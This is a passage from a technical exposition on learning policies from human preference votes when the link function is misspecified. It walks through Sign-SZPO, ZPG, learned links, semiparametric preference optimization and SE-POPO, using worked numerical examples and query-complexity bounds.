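The second difference is 1.64 times the first under the logistic link and 1.5 times under the bent one. If the bold policy gives the excellent answer 61 per cent of the time, its average reward relative to the steady policy is −0.024 under the logistic link and +0.005 under the bent link, so the better policy depends on which link is true. Even unlimited votes on these three answers cannot show which policy is better, because the two links predict identical votes.

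The printed proof gives the excellent answer a probability of 39 per cent and the poor one 61 per cent. This makes the steady policy best under both links, so the weights appear to have been swapped. The lemma still holds, because the two links favour different policies whenever the excellent answer has a probability between 60 and 62 per cent. That range is narrow, and choosing the wrong policy does little harm in this example, because the bent link stays close to the logistic shape at the shares involved.

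### Keeping only the order

One option is to stop relying on the sizes of reward differences. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only what they call order consistency. If its scores are an increasing function of the true rewards, the best answer still has the highest score, even if every difference is the wrong size.

A wrong link is often harmless for a single pair. If the true link is F and the fitted link is the logistic function σ, a true reward difference x is estimated as σ⁻¹(F(x)). This estimate increases with x because F and σ are both increasing, and it has the right sign if both links equal one half at zero. A developer who only wants the highest-scoring of several answers doesn't use the sizes of the reward differences.

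However, the developer can also get the order wrong by inferring it from a chain of comparisons. Suppose that evaluators follow the probit link and that A's reward is 2 higher than C's. B's reward is 1 higher than D's, and D's is 1.1 higher than C's, so B is 2.1 above C and slightly better than A. Nobody compares A with B. Inverting the logistic link puts A 3.76 above C but B only 1.67 + 1.85 = 3.52 above C, because it stretches one large gap more than two smaller ones. The fitted scores therefore rank A above B, although every vote share is exact. Comparing A with B directly would expose the mistake.

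A perfect ranking of the three answers is not enough to choose between the bold and steady policies. Both links in Lemma 2 give the same order, but the choice depends on the relative sizes of the reward differences, which order consistency does not preserve.

### Keeping only the sign

Zhang and Ying's Sign-SZPO algorithm replaces the inverse link with a majority vote and uses even less information about each comparison.

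1. Draw a random direction v, with one normal random number for each parameter of the policy. Make an altered policy by adding μv to the parameters, where μ is a small number called the perturbation distance.
2. Let both policies produce a batch of D outputs. Ask an evaluator which batch has the higher average reward. Do this N times with fresh batches.
3. If most of the N votes favour the altered policy, move the parameters along v. If most favour the old policy, move them along −v.
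4. Repeat with a new direction, for T updates in total.

A 51-to-49 vote and a unanimous vote produce steps of the same length, which the developer sets through the learning rate. The program contains no link function.

The method works because directions that improve the policy tend to align with the gradient, the direction in which average reward rises fastest. For a small μ, moving along v improves average reward by approximately μ times the inner product of the gradient and v. If the votes always matched the sign of that product, the average step would point exactly along the gradient, with a length of √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the learning rate.

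Suppose a policy has two parameters, and raising them improves the average reward at rates of 3 and 4 respectively. The average step is 0.80 × (0.6, 0.8), or (0.48, 0.64), before multiplying by the learning rate. The step would be the same if both rates were ten times smaller, so the program does not recover the overall steepness. It does recover the ratio of 3 to 4, because a random direction that raises one parameter and lowers the other wins the vote only if the gain outweighs the loss.

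If each of N votes favours the better policy with probability 1/2 + u, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the majority is wrong to at most e^(−2Nu²), and the actual chance is usually smaller. When each vote is right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong 16 per cent of the time with 101 votes and less than 0.1 per cent of the time with 1,001. When each vote is right only 51 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong 42 per cent of the time with 101 votes, and reducing that to 5 per cent takes about 6,800 votes.

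The votes can therefore detect only margins larger than about 1/√N. Under a link with slope σ′(0) at zero, this corresponds to a gap of about 1/(σ′(0)√N) in average reward. A larger μ makes the gap between the two policies larger and easier to detect, but it also makes the straight-line approximation to the improvement less accurate. Balancing the two effects, Zhang and Ying prove that the expected length of the gradient, at a policy picked at random from the T updates, is of order

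√d · ( √(H/T) + 1/(√σ′(0) · N^(1/4)) + √ε_D ),

apart from logarithms. Here d is the number of parameters and H is the reward range. The gradient's length is zero at a stationary policy, which no tiny change to the parameters can noticeably improve, though a very different policy might still be better. Halving the first term takes four times as many updates, and halving the second takes sixteen times as many votes per update.

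### When the majority prefers the worse policy

Zhang and Ying call the last term, ε_D, distinguishability. It is the gap in average reward above which the expected vote always favours the better policy by a definite margin, whichever two policies the evaluators compare. Below this gap, the majority may prefer the worse policy, and when it does, polling more people makes the wrong result more certain.

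They give an example with three actions. The first always earns a reward of 1 and the second always earns 2. The third earns 5 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, so its average is also 1. The old policy always takes the first action. The new policy takes the second action with probability ε and the third otherwise. Its average reward is 1 + ε, so it is better than the old policy for every positive ε.

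If noiseless evaluators compare one output from each policy, the new policy wins with probability 0.2 + 0.8ε, which exceeds one half only when ε is above 0.375. The threshold is 0.277 under the logistic link and zero under a link that is linear over the whole reward range. With a linear link, the average vote depends only on the average reward, so an occasional reward of 5 gets its full weight. Evaluators who nearly always pick the better output give that reward too little weight, because an output that beats a reward of 1 by a wide margin gets no more votes than one that beats it narrowly.

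Larger batches reduce the problem because the average of a batch gets closer to the policy's true average. When ε is 0.1, evaluators without noise prefer the new policy only 28 per cent of the time when they compare single outputs, but about 69 per cent of the time when they compare batches of 100. In general, ε_D shrinks at least as fast as H/√D, up to logarithmic factors, so halving its contribution to the bound can take batches sixteen times as large.

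These batches also explain why the guarantee does not contradict Lemma 2. In the lemma, evaluators compare single answers. With the probability of 61 per cent, the bold policy wins 50.5 per cent of the votes under either link, so a majority vote among many evaluators chooses it even when the logistic link is true and the steady policy is better. The guarantee allows for this error through ε_D.

Batch comparisons provide information that the three vote shares in the lemma do not contain. With just two answers per batch, the bold policy wins 49.7 per cent of the votes if the logistic link is true and 50.5 per cent if the bent link is true. The majority now favours the correct policy in both cases, although detecting a margin of 0.3 percentage points with a 5 per cent risk of error takes about 72,000 votes. As with Lemma 3, the evaluators weigh the gain against the loss themselves, here when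 they judge a batch with one excellent and one poor answer.

Sign-SZPO assumes that people's votes depend only on the difference between the average rewards of the two batches, instead of requiring the link function to be known. This assumption becomes less plausible as the batches grow.

### Tests with a mismatched link

Zhang and Ying tested the algorithm on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. In each of 1,000 updates, 101 simulated evaluators compared one output from each policy. The evaluators followed either a logistic or a linear link, while the competing methods that need a link always assumed the logistic one. The next table gives the final returns, averaged over 50 runs. The inverse-link method is Zhang and Ying's earlier algorithm, online DPO is a version of direct preference optimization that collects new votes during training, and the evolution strategy keeps whichever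 policy the evaluators prefer.

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic votes | HalfCheetah, linear votes | Hopper, logistic votes | Hopper, linear votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| Inverse-link method | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |

Sign-SZPO lost about 50 points on each robot when the link changed, while the inverse-link method lost 388 and 248. With the correct link, the inverse-link method scored higher on HalfCheetah and almost the same on Hopper, so discarding the size of the vote somewhat reduced performance.

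The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the wrong link. The settings make the logistic evaluators 1.5 times as sensitive to small reward differences as the linear ones on HalfCheetah, and 1.25 times on Hopper, so some of the decline could come from noisier votes. The evolution strategy also lost 415 points on Hopper, even though it assumes no link.

The inverse-link method still trained useful policies under the wrong link. Zhang and Ying explain that it recovers the correct sign for each pair and gets only the step length wrong, so it behaves like Sign-SZPO with an erratic learning rate. In another test, on a grid with random disturbances, the inverse-link method reached about the same final return as Sign-SZPO but more slowly. The robots' movements are nearly deterministic, so a majority is unlikely to prefer the worse policy. A task with rare, severe failures would be a harder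 test of a method that uses only signs.

### Learning the link along with the scores

Discarding sizes is unnecessary if the link can be estimated from the votes. Yamasaki estimates the scores and the link alternately, starting with scores fitted using the logistic link. The program then holds the scores fixed and uses isotonic regression to find the increasing curve that best matches the observed vote shares. It adjusts the scores to fit the new curve and repeats these two steps.

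To see how the curve-fitting step works, suppose that pairs with fitted differences of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 have vote shares of 62, 58, 80 and 90 per cent, each based on the same number of votes. The first two shares are in the wrong order, so the program replaces both with their average, 60 per cent. It then joins the points with straight lines and makes the curve symmetric around zero.

Each round fits the training data at least as well as the one before, but the program may not reach the best possible fit, because adjusting the scores can lead to a local optimum once the link is no longer logistic. Yamasaki reports that the method could improve predictions and rankings on simulated data and on results from football, baseball and tennis, but reward-modelling datasets are much sparser than sports results.

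The learned curve often has flat stretches, like the one at 60 per cent in the example, and inverting the curve there cannot give a definite reward difference. If a flat stretch includes zero, the program predicts a tie between items with different scores, which Yamasaki considers an advantage when the data are too sparse to rank them. The curve is also flat beyond the largest difference in the data, so large reward differences, for which the choice of link matters most, are the hardest to recover.

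A flexible curve does not overcome Lemma 2 either. The logistic link and the bent link both fit the three vote shares perfectly but with different scores, so a program would keep the scores of whichever link it started from.

### When the answers are varied enough to identify the link

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, gives a condition under which the votes do determine the ratios of reward differences. Imagine that two sets of rewards explain the same votes through different links. The differences in one set must then be an increasing function m of the differences in the other. Reward differences also add along a chain. If a pair of answers differs by u, the next pair by v and the outer pair by u + v, then

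m(u) + m(v) = m(u + v).

If the available answers are varied enough for this to hold throughout the range, and v can be arbitrarily small, the only increasing solutions are straight lines through zero, m(u) = a·u. The two sets of rewards then differ only in their unit, so every ratio is the same in both.

This argument does not apply to Lemma 2 because the lemma has only three answers. The equation therefore has to hold at only one point, and it does, since 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. A fourth answer halfway between the excellent and plain ones on the logistic scale would rule out the bent link. Each half of the gap would get a vote share of 60.4 per cent, which the bent link converts to 0.104. Two such steps make 0.209 instead of 0.2, so the bent link would predict 70.9 per cent for excellent over plain instead of the observed 70. Detecting this discrepancy would take about 11,000 votes. Some other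 link might still fit all four answers, which is why the theorem needs a rich set of answers.

The unknown unit does not matter for the kind of training that Kallus studies. The goal there is the policy with the highest average reward among those whose Kullback-Leibler divergence from a reference policy stays within a fixed budget. For that policy, the reward of an answer equals β·ln(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each question, where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained and reference policies give the answer. Doubling every reward doubles β and leaves the policy unchanged. The votes therefore depend on the policy's own log-probability ratios through an unknown increasing curve, and Kallus proposes three ways to fit the policy without specifying that curve:

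- **Profiling** finds the best increasing link for each candidate policy and keeps the policy with the best fit. This resembles the isotonic method. It converges to the right policy under the theory's assumptions, but the theory gives no rate.
- **Orthogonalizing** estimates the vote share as a smooth function of the difference in log-probability ratios and fits the policy using that estimate. Errors in the estimated link affect the policy mainly through their square, so a moderately accurate estimate is enough. The method cannot tell a policy from its opposite, so a final step checks the direction against the votes.
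- **Ranking** compares one pair of answers with another. A vote for the first answer in one pair and against it in another suggests that the reward difference is larger in the first case. A good policy orders as many such cases correctly as possible.

The ranking method keeps more information than the signs of the reward differences alone. For a flexible policy, many sets of rewards favor the same answer in every pair but differ in the sizes of the reward differences. Comparing the sizes of these differences across pairs rules out most of those sets.

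All three methods assume that the policy class contains the best policy. They also assume that one link applies to every pair, which rules out evaluators who are noisier about some pairs than others. A method that uses only signs can tolerate this variation as long as the better item in each pair still wins more than half of the votes.

Kallus tested the methods on simulated votes, with probabilities set by the average of two logistic curves shifted by s in opposite directions. At s = 0, the average is an ordinary logistic curve with a steepness of 4, and an answer whose reward is 0.5 higher gets 88 per cent of the votes. At s = 1.5, it gets only 51 per cent. Each run used 1,000 votes and a small neural network. Direct preference optimization did well at s = 0 and got worse as s grew. The orthogonalized method was best throughout. Profiling was weaker at small shifts but stayed nearly level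 as s grew, while the practical ranking method declined at large shifts because it approximates the ranking objective with a logistic training loss.

A second experiment trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on simulated votes on pairs of answers to 5,000 questions, with true rewards taken from an existing reward model. Direct preference optimization again deteriorated under the shifted links. Here the ranking method was the most stable of the three, and the two methods that estimate the link were erratic. Kallus advises reading the result qualitatively because the experiment had only four repetitions. The shifted links are also extreme, with a nearly flat middle that neither the logistic nor the probit link has. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how much a developer would gain if human votes followed a probit curve instead of a logistic one.

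## What errors in recovered differences do to the trained policy

Even with the right link and independent evaluators, finite panels and trimming leave errors in the recovered reward differences. Training on these differences may average the errors out, pass them on to the policy, or make them larger. Zhang and Ying's inverse-link method, zeroth-order policy gradient (ZPG), is the easiest case to follow because it has no reward model between the votes and the policy. "Zeroth-order" means that the method estimates a slope by comparing values at two points, without computing a derivative.

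### One update of ZPG

1. As in Sign-SZPO, make an altered policy by adding μv to the parameters, where μ is the perturbation distance. Here the random direction v has length 1.
2. Let both policies act, and collect N pairs of outcomes, with one outcome from each policy in every pair.
3. Ask M evaluators about each pair, trim the vote share and apply the inverse link.
4. Average the N recovered differences. The result estimates how much the alteration improved the average reward.
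5. Multiply that average by d/μ, where d is the number of parameters, and move the parameters along v by the result times the learning rate.

The two-parameter policy from the last section, whose average reward rises at rates of 3 and 4, shows why ZPG multiplies each improvement by d/μ. With μ = 0.1, changing the first parameter by μ raises the average reward by 0.3. Since d/μ is 20, the estimated gradient is (6, 0). Changing the second parameter by the same amount raises the average reward by 0.4 and gives an estimate of (0, 8). The mean of the two estimates is (3, 4), the true gradient. Dividing by μ converts an improvement into a slope, and multiplying by d compensates for measuring only one component of the gradient at a time. Unlike Sign-SZPO, ZPG recovers the length of the gradient as well as its direction.

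### More pairs can make a wrong update more certain

Each recovered difference is the gap in average reward between the two policies, plus three errors. The two outcomes may be better or worse than their policies' averages, the panel may split unusually, and the inverse link adds a bias. The first two errors are as likely to raise the average of N recovered differences as to lower it, so their effect shrinks like 1/√N, but the bias does not shrink.

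These errors can make training favour a worse policy. Suppose a policy always gives a plain answer, and an altered version occasionally gives a bold one. The bold answer's reward is 1 higher than the plain answer's 80 per cent of the time and 6 lower the other 20 per cent, so it is 0.4 lower on average. The evaluators follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the program trims at H = 6. The next table gives the average recovered difference when a bold answer is compared with a plain one.

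| Evaluators M | Average recovered difference, bold minus plain |
|---|---|
| 1 | +1.02 |
| 3 | +0.74 |
| 10 | −0.18 |
| 100 | −0.32 |
| True value | −0.40 |

With one or three evaluators per pair, the program learns to give bold answers, because small panels exaggerate the frequent gain of 1 while trimming stops them from exaggerating the loss of 6. Training on a million pairs would only make the program choose the worse answer more reliably. With ten evaluators the sign is right, but the recovered loss is still less than half the true loss. With a hundred, most of the remaining error comes from the loss of 6, which lies at the trimming limit and is recovered as 5.67 on average.

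### Why the proof magnifies the bias by d/μ

Step 5 multiplies the average, including its bias, by d/μ. With d = 100 parameters and μ = 0.1, a bias of 0.02 becomes an error of 20 along v.

A smaller μ makes this worse if the bias stays the same. Suppose the average reward rises at a rate of 1 along v, and the average recovered difference is always 0.02 too high. With μ = 0.1, the true improvement is 0.10 and the average recovered difference is 0.12, so the program estimates a slope of 1.2. With μ = 0.01, the true improvement is 0.01 and the average recovered difference is 0.03, so the estimated slope is 3.

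Earlier zeroth-order methods, which could measure the function directly, used a very small μ to keep the straight-line approximation accurate. Zhang and Ying cannot do this in their proof, so they choose μ to balance two errors in the gradient. Ignoring L and constant factors, the bias adds at most d√(ln M/M)/μ, and the curvature of the average reward adds at most dμ. These bounds are equal when μ² = √(ln M/M), and the square of each is then d²√(ln M/M). Randomness in the outcomes requires a similar compromise, so the final μ² is on the order of the larger of 1/√M and H/√(dN).

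The proof must also show that the bias does not accumulate over many updates. When the gradient is large, expected progress is proportional to the square of its norm, while the harm from bias is proportional only to the norm, so progress outweighs the harm. When the gradient is small, the harm is small too. Without this argument and the larger μ, the bound would contain a term that grows like √(T/M), and longer training would need ever larger panels.

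### The convergence rate

After T updates, Zhang and Ying pick one of the policies visited at random. They prove that the expected squared length of the gradient there is of order

Hd/T + d²√(ln M)/√M + Hd√d/√N.

The first term comes from stopping after T updates, the second from estimating vote shares with M evaluators, and the third from judging a policy by N outcomes. As with Sign-SZPO, a small gradient does not mean that the policy is the best available.

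The bound is on the squared length, so if the second term dominates, halving the length takes sixteen times as many evaluators per comparison.

The total number of votes is T × M × N. To bring each term down to about ε, the program needs T of order Hd/ε, M of order d⁴/ε² and N of order H²d³/ε², apart from logarithms. Multiplying these gives the paper's query count,

TMN of order (d⁸H³/ε⁵) ln(d/ε).

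Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the number of votes in the guarantee by 256, and halving ε multiplies it by 32. For a language model with billions of parameters, this number has no practical meaning.

The headline rate also omits the Lipschitz constant L. In the last line of the proof, the second term is multiplied by L² and the other two by L. Zhang and Ying use L for both the steepness of the inverse link and the smoothness of the average reward, and treat it as fixed. Under the Bradley-Terry model, L² is about 490 at H = 3 and about 23,000 at H = 5.

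The theorem requires M to be at least of order H², but only to make the second, quickly vanishing term of Lemma 1 smaller than the first. The proof specifically requires M ≥ 4(H/L)² and M ≥ 8(H/L)^(2/3). For the logistic link, H/L never exceeds 0.23, so three evaluators satisfy both conditions. The requirement therefore doesn't help determine how many evaluators an accurate panel needs.

### How loose the evaluator term is

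The second term is based on Lemma 1's 1/√M rate, although the bias shrinks at the faster rate of 1/M away from the trimming limits. For the Bradley-Terry model, the bias formula given earlier simplifies to sinh(x)/M, where x is the reward difference and sinh(x) = (e^x − e^(−x))/2. With 1,000 evaluators, the bias is about 0.001 at a reward difference of 1 and 0.01 at a difference of 3.

If no pair were near the limits, balancing the same two errors would give μ² of order 1/M and an evaluator term of d²/M instead of d²/√M. The program would then need M of order d²/ε, and the total number of votes would fall to about d⁶H³/ε⁴. This result also relies on vote noise averaging out over independent panels, which the original proof does not use. The reduction does not extend to pairs at the limits, because of their clipping bias.

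A second and probably more important source of looseness is the proof's assumption that the bias stays the same size as μ shrinks. In the bold-answer example, the bias shrinks with μ. With ten evaluators, each bold answer contributes an error of about 0.22. If the altered policy gives bold answers 10 per cent of the time, the average over all pairs is off by 0.022, and if it gives them 1 per cent of the time, by 0.0022. Making μ ten times smaller makes the bias ten times smaller, so dividing the bias by μ leaves the error in the slope unchanged.

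This holds whenever the probabilities of the outcomes change smoothly with the parameters. When the two policies are identical, differences of x and −x are equally likely, so their biases cancel exactly under a symmetric link, and they almost cancel when the policies are nearly identical. An asymmetric link leaves a constant error, but ZPG adds it along a random direction at each update, so it makes training noisier without pushing the policy consistently one way.

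Under these conditions, the bias stays bounded as μ shrinks, but it gives ZPG a slightly different objective. ZPG raises the average recovered difference against the current policy when it should raise the average reward. With M = 1, the average recovered difference is a multiple of the vote share, minus a constant. A developer should still avoid a tiny μ, because d/μ magnifies the random errors, and averaging them out then takes more pairs.

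### The grid experiments

In Zhang and Ying's grid experiment, each of the 25 squares has an even chance of holding a reward. The rewards are drawn from a standard normal distribution, so some are negative. The agent starts in the centre and takes 20 steps, each of which has a 0.4 probability of going opposite to the direction it chose. The policy has 100 parameters, one for each combination of square and direction.

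ZPG made 1,000 updates, each from 1,000 pairs of attempts, with 1,000 simulated evaluators per pair, for a total of a billion votes. A variant called ZBCPG changes only 20 randomly chosen parameters at a time. The baselines were direct preference optimization (DPO), its online version, and a reward model followed by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives the average return of the final policies.

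| Method | Logistic votes, M = 1,000 | Weibull votes, M = 1,000 | Weibull votes, M = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZPG | 1.94 | 2.13 | 2.02 |
| ZBCPG | 1.91 | 1.90 | 2.16 |
| Reward model and PPO | 1.80 | 1.72 | 1.63 |
| Online DPO | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| DPO | −4.13 | −4.25 | −4.22 |

Nearly every value has a margin of ±0.08 or ±0.09. For the last column, the number of evaluators is 100 in the paper's text and table but 200 in the caption of the matching figure.

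Cutting the panel by at least four fifths did not clearly hurt performance. ZPG lost 0.11, while ZBCPG gained 0.26, which is larger than the margins of error. Smaller panels are unlikely to have caused that gain. More likely, the margins cover only how precisely the researchers evaluated each final policy, using 100,000 runs, and leave out how much results vary when training is repeated. If so, the differences between ZPG and the reward model are uncertain too, especially the gap of 0.14 with logistic votes. DPO's failure is too large to be chance. Its loss function is valid only if an action always has the same result, and the wind makes results vary.

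The returns of ZPG and ZBCPG fluctuated more during training than those of the baselines, and smaller panels of evaluators made the fluctuations larger. In another test, Zhang and Ying split the parameters of ZBCPG into blocks and the evaluators into equally many sub-panels, so that several agents could work at once. With five blocks, each pair had 200 evaluators, and 25 blocks would leave 40. More blocks made training faster but led to a worse final policy. Zhang and Ying attribute this to the larger bias of small panels, although the number of blocks also changed how many parameters each agent altered.

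These results agree with the claim that a moderate panel is enough, but they can't confirm the constants in the theory. With trimming at 0.001, Lemma 1 bounds the mean error of each recovered difference by 118, although estimates under the logistic link always lie between −6.9 and 6.9. The convergence rate is no more informative, because with d = 100 and M = 1,000 its second term is about 830 even if L is 1, while good policies in this task earn about 2.

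### Many agents with separate panels

In 2026, Dai and colleagues extended ZPG to networks of agents. Each agent has its own panel of evaluators, which sees only that agent and others within a fixed number of links, and the agent updates its policy from that panel's votes. Agents draw their perturbations from a normal distribution, because making the combined perturbation exactly one unit long would require them all to coordinate.

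Observing only a neighbourhood for a limited time adds an error that more votes cannot remove. This error shrinks exponentially as the neighbourhood and the observation time grow, but if each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, extending the neighbourhood by one link reduces the part of the gradient error that comes from the limited neighbourhood by only 10 per cent.

The new theorem gives a better dependence on the number of parameters. For a fixed number of agents, it implies a T of order d²/ε, an N of order d/ε² and an M of order d²/ε², ignoring logarithms. The product is d⁵/ε⁵, compared with d⁸/ε⁵ for ZPG. If both proofs are right, much of the original count came from the analysis rather than the problem. But every agent needs its own panel, so the total number of votes also grows with the number of agents. The theorem also keeps the Lipschitz constant of the inverse link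 as a separate factor in the evaluator term.

In a test with four agents on a grid, Dai and colleagues varied the numbers of evaluators and pairs separately. Increasing evaluators from 200 to 1,000 brought consistent but modest gains, while increasing pairs per update from 100 to 500 brought larger ones. In a harder task where 20 predators chase 10 prey, more pairs also helped, and the method beat both DPO and an actor-critic algorithm that received the true rewards.

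They write that this pattern agrees with their theorem, where they assume that the error from having few pairs dominates. But the theorem's bound includes only the larger of the two errors. With the settings of the four-agent test, and leaving out a factor common to both, the term for pairs is 200. The term for evaluators is at least 660, because L is at least 4 for the logistic link. Taken literally, the bound implies that more evaluators would help and more pairs would not. The experiment showed nearly the opposite, as one would expect if the bound greatly overstates the error from evaluators.

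Dai and colleagues also suggest that a pre-trained preference model could supply the votes. That would make large panels cheap, but repeated votes from one model would all be subject to that model's errors.

### Asking only when the reward is uncertain

ZPG discards its votes after every update, so if the policy produces the same pair of outcomes a thousand times, ZPG needs a thousand panels of evaluators. Wang and colleagues avoid this with what they call a preference-to-reward interface, which sits between the evaluators and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

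The interface starts with a set of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one, and with a single reference trajectory collected by acting at random. When the learning algorithm asks for the reward of a new trajectory, the interface does the following:

1. If it has already given that trajectory a reward, it returns the same number.
2. Otherwise it checks how much the remaining candidates disagree about the difference between the new trajectory and the reference. If they nearly agree, it returns the value from any of them, without consulting anybody.
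3. If they disagree, m evaluators compare the new trajectory with the reference. The interface inverts the link, returns the recovered difference, and discards candidates that fit the recovered differences badly.

All rewards are relative to the same reference, which only shifts them by a constant.

Errors do less damage here because the program never divides them by a small perturbation. If every reward the interface returns is within 0.1 of the truth, then every policy's average reward is also within 0.1 of its true value, and the policy that looks best falls short of the real best by at most 0.2. The learning algorithm still has to find that policy using imperfect rewards, so Wang and colleagues require an algorithm that tolerates errors up to some size g, and they show that many standard algorithms do.

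The number of panels depends on how many trajectories can surprise someone who knows the rewards of the earlier ones. The technical measure of this is the eluder dimension, D. For rewards that are weighted sums of d features, D is about d. Each panel needs of the order of DL²/g² evaluators, so the total number of votes is of order

D²L²/g²,

apart from logarithms. This count does not increase with the number of trajectories that the learning algorithm collects. For a problem with finitely many states and actions, g is proportional to ε/H, and the votes grow like 1/ε² instead of 1/ε⁵. The two values of ε are not comparable, though. Here ε is the shortfall from the best possible average reward, a far stronger guarantee than a short gradient.

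The interface's stronger guarantee requires a stronger assumption, that the set of candidates it starts with contains the true reward function. ZPG needs no model of the reward. Keeping track of every candidate in such a set may also be impractical for a neural network.

Wang and colleagues also describe a version, P-OMLE, that collects one vote on each comparison and fits all the votes together by likelihood, as a reward model does. In their example, this reduces the dependence on the eluder dimension from cubic to linear. The number of votes then also depends on how hard the environment is to learn, and it still depends on L².

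The choice of reference trajectory also matters. A reference collected by acting at random is probably poor, so comparisons against it become more lopsided as the policy improves.

### Ranking answers without measuring large differences

Suppose that the original policy's answer to a question has a reward of 0, the current policy's answer has a reward of 6, and the best possible answer has a reward of 8. Against the original policy's answer, the current policy's answer wins 99.75 per cent of votes and the best answer wins 99.97 per cent. Telling these shares apart with reasonable confidence would take about 2,500 votes for each comparison. If evaluators compare the current policy's answer with the best answer directly, the best answer wins 88 per cent of votes, and about seven votes are enough.

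A developer who only wants the best answer doesn't need to know that its reward is 8 higher than the first answer's. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) build an algorithm on this observation in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, where R_max is the reward range H. They point out that every earlier bound for algorithms that collect votes during training grows exponentially with H, because the proofs convert errors in preference probabilities into errors in rewards, which introduces the factor L. They argue that this exponential growth is a real weakness when the second answer in each pair comes from a fixed, inferior policy.

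The SE-POPO algorithm divides training into intervals. In each interval, the policy being trained supplies the first answer in every pair, and a fixed policy, called the sampler, supplies the second. At the end of the interval, the trained policy becomes the new sampler. The sampler therefore improves along with the policy, which keeps the comparisons informative.

SE-POPO also changes how the policy explores. To encourage the policy to try uncertain answers, earlier methods favoured candidate rewards under which it could earn a lot, whereas SE-POPO favours candidates under which it would often beat the sampler. This bonus is an average probability and cannot exceed 1, so assuming enormous rewards that no vote could confirm increases it little. The rest of the training objective is the same as for DPO.

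A lemma connects winning votes with earning reward. Let y be the policy's answer, y′ the sampler's answer and y* the best answer to the same question. If y is at most 1 better than y′, then

r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20H · [P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)].

If a policy's answers do nearly as well against the sampler as the best answers would, the policy must also earn nearly as much reward as they would. The factor 20H is proportional to the reward range, where earlier arguments had e^H. The linear factor is possible because an answer whose reward is at most 1 higher than the sampler's wins at most 73 per cent of the votes, so a better answer can still win noticeably more.

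For example, suppose the sampler's answer has a reward of 6, the policy's answer 6.5 and the best answer 8. The policy's answer wins 62 per cent of votes against the sampler's, and the best answer would win 88 per cent. With H = 8, the lemma limits the shortfall to about 41, but the actual shortfall is 1.5. The constant is loose, but at H = 20 the factor is 400, compared with nearly 500 million for L.

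The lemma does not apply when the reward of the policy's answer exceeds that of the sampler's by more than 1. The policy has then made definite progress, and replacing the sampler preserves that gain. Since rewards span a range of H, there can be at most about H such gains on any question. The successive samplers that SE-POPO creates as it runs act as the intermediate items in a chain of comparisons.

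With these changes, Chen and colleagues prove that the number of votes grows only polynomially with H. They also report that SE-POPO needed fewer samples than competing methods in tests on language models. The proof assumes that votes follow the Bradley-Terry model and that rewards stay within a finite range, so it doesn't cover evaluators who guess on some votes. Evaluators must also be available throughout training, because a dataset collected in advance would contain only answers from the first sampler.

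The method suits tasks in which the policy can choose the best answer to each question separately. It uses DPO's formula linking rewards to the policy's probabilities, and as Zhang and Ying note, that formula fails when an action's outcome depends partly on chance. In their windy grid, an action can lead to a small gain on most attempts and a large loss on a few. Whether the action is worth taking depends on the size of the loss, which an almost unanimous vote does not reveal.
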